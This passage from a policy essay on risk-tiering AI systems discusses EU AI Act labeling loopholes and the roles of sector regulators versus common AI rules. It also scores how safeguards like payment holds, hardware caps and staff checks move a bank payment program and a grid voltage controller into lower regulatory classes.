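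The final version may make these examples clearer, but for now two companies could sell nearly the same anomaly detector and end up in different classes. The operator's legal status matters too. McCann FitzGerald points out that the same infrastructure system is outside this category if no government has designated its operator as a critical entity.

Toh and Jain let a declared purpose raise a system's tier but never lower it, which is a good partial answer to the labeling problem. The EU relies more on disclosure. A provider that claims an exemption for a system on the high-risk list, on the grounds that it poses no significant risk, must document its reasons and register the system in a public database. A provider that decides its product was never a safety component seems to have no such duty. Companies could also present 1,000 identical controllers as 1,000 separate systems, so a regulator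 should count all units that share the same software together.

### Sector regulators and AI rules

Most of the six systems already have a regulator, and some people think those regulators should also handle the consequences of AI. The regulators know the equipment, and the right questions differ by field. An electricity regulator can ask for relay settings, while a financial regulator can ask how long a bank holds a suspicious payment. Aviation regulators were ranking software by its worst failure long before anyone proposed AI tiers. Adding a second authority could also make companies prove the same thing twice.

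The EU has moved partly in this direction. Its 2026 amendment to the AI Act leaves AI in machinery, which could include warehouse robots, mainly to machinery law. It also allows the Commission to limit some of the AI Act's requirements where other product-safety laws protect people equally well. For feed rankers on very large platforms, the assessment starts with the risk reports that the Digital Services Act already requires. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment changes too little and mostly buys time, while leaving excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

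The European Commission argues that existing laws give some protection but don't deal with problems specific to AI. For example, people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision. An inspector who knows electrical transformers may not know how to test a neural network for the one voltage pattern that makes it fail.

The record of sector regulators is mixed. The US aviation regulator certified the 737 MAX, and NERC's warning to grid companies about data centers carried no penalties. But both cases involved ordinary automation, so a law on AI would have covered neither. They are stronger evidence for better regulation of automation in general than for a separate AI regulator.

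A stronger argument for common rules is that some failures cross sectors. The CrowdStrike update hit several industries at once, and a regulator that oversees only banks cannot see how many airlines depend on the same program. Other systems have no obvious regulator. For example, competition law may not cover what pricing software does, and large feeds in Europe had no dedicated regulator before the Digital Services Act.

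It therefore seems best for sector regulators to judge the ceiling, coupling and reversibility, because these depend on the equipment, and for common AI rules to cover testing, shared software and systems that no one else oversees. The EU's new approach to machinery is a reasonable model. The Commission has to write the AI Act's main requirements into machinery law, and they should apply there by 2 August 2028. Machinery makers will then deal mainly with one set of rules that still covers AI.

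### Moving a system into a safer class

A company can often improve a system's scores without touching the AI. Suppose the bank makes three changes to its payment program:

1. It holds each payment to a new recipient for a day and asks the customer to confirm it by phone.
2. It caps the program's total payments at £5 million an hour, using a separate device that the program can't change.
3. It has staff check the totals every hour and stop the program if they look wrong.

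| | Before | After | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ceiling | 2 | 1 | A few million pounds is a small loss for a large bank |
| Coupling | 2 | 2 | Others still wait for the money |
| Authority | 3 | 2 | The program acts alone only below the cap |
| Time to harm | 3 | 2 | A day for new recipients, seconds for known ones |
| Reversibility | 3 | 2 | The bank can cancel held payments by itself |
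| Replication | 2 | 2 | Same program, same customers |
| Accumulation | 2 | 2 | Small errors can still add up |
| **Sum** | **17** | **13** | |
| **Product** | **432** | **64** | |

The program is no longer in the strict class under any of the four rules, although it makes as many mistakes as before. The drawback is a day's delay when customers first send money to someone. A eurozone bank probably couldn't hold all these payments, because instant transfers must arrive within ten seconds, so it would have to rely more on the cap. The cap also limits the loss from mistaken payments to known recipients, like Citibank's to Revlon's lenders.

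The voltage controller is harder to improve because it needs to act within seconds. Its owner could install hardware that limits the total change in voltage to a narrow band. If engineers calculated the band correctly, this might lower the controller's ceiling and authority scores from 3 to 2. But its coupling and time-to-harm scores would stay at 3, since they depend on the surrounding grid.

With those changes, the controller's scores would sum to 17 and multiply to 432, so the sum, product and worst-score rules would all keep it in the strict class. Only the ordered questions would move it to ordinary rules, so only they would give the utility a reason to pay for the hardware. The regulator would still have to check that the band is narrow enough on a bad day.
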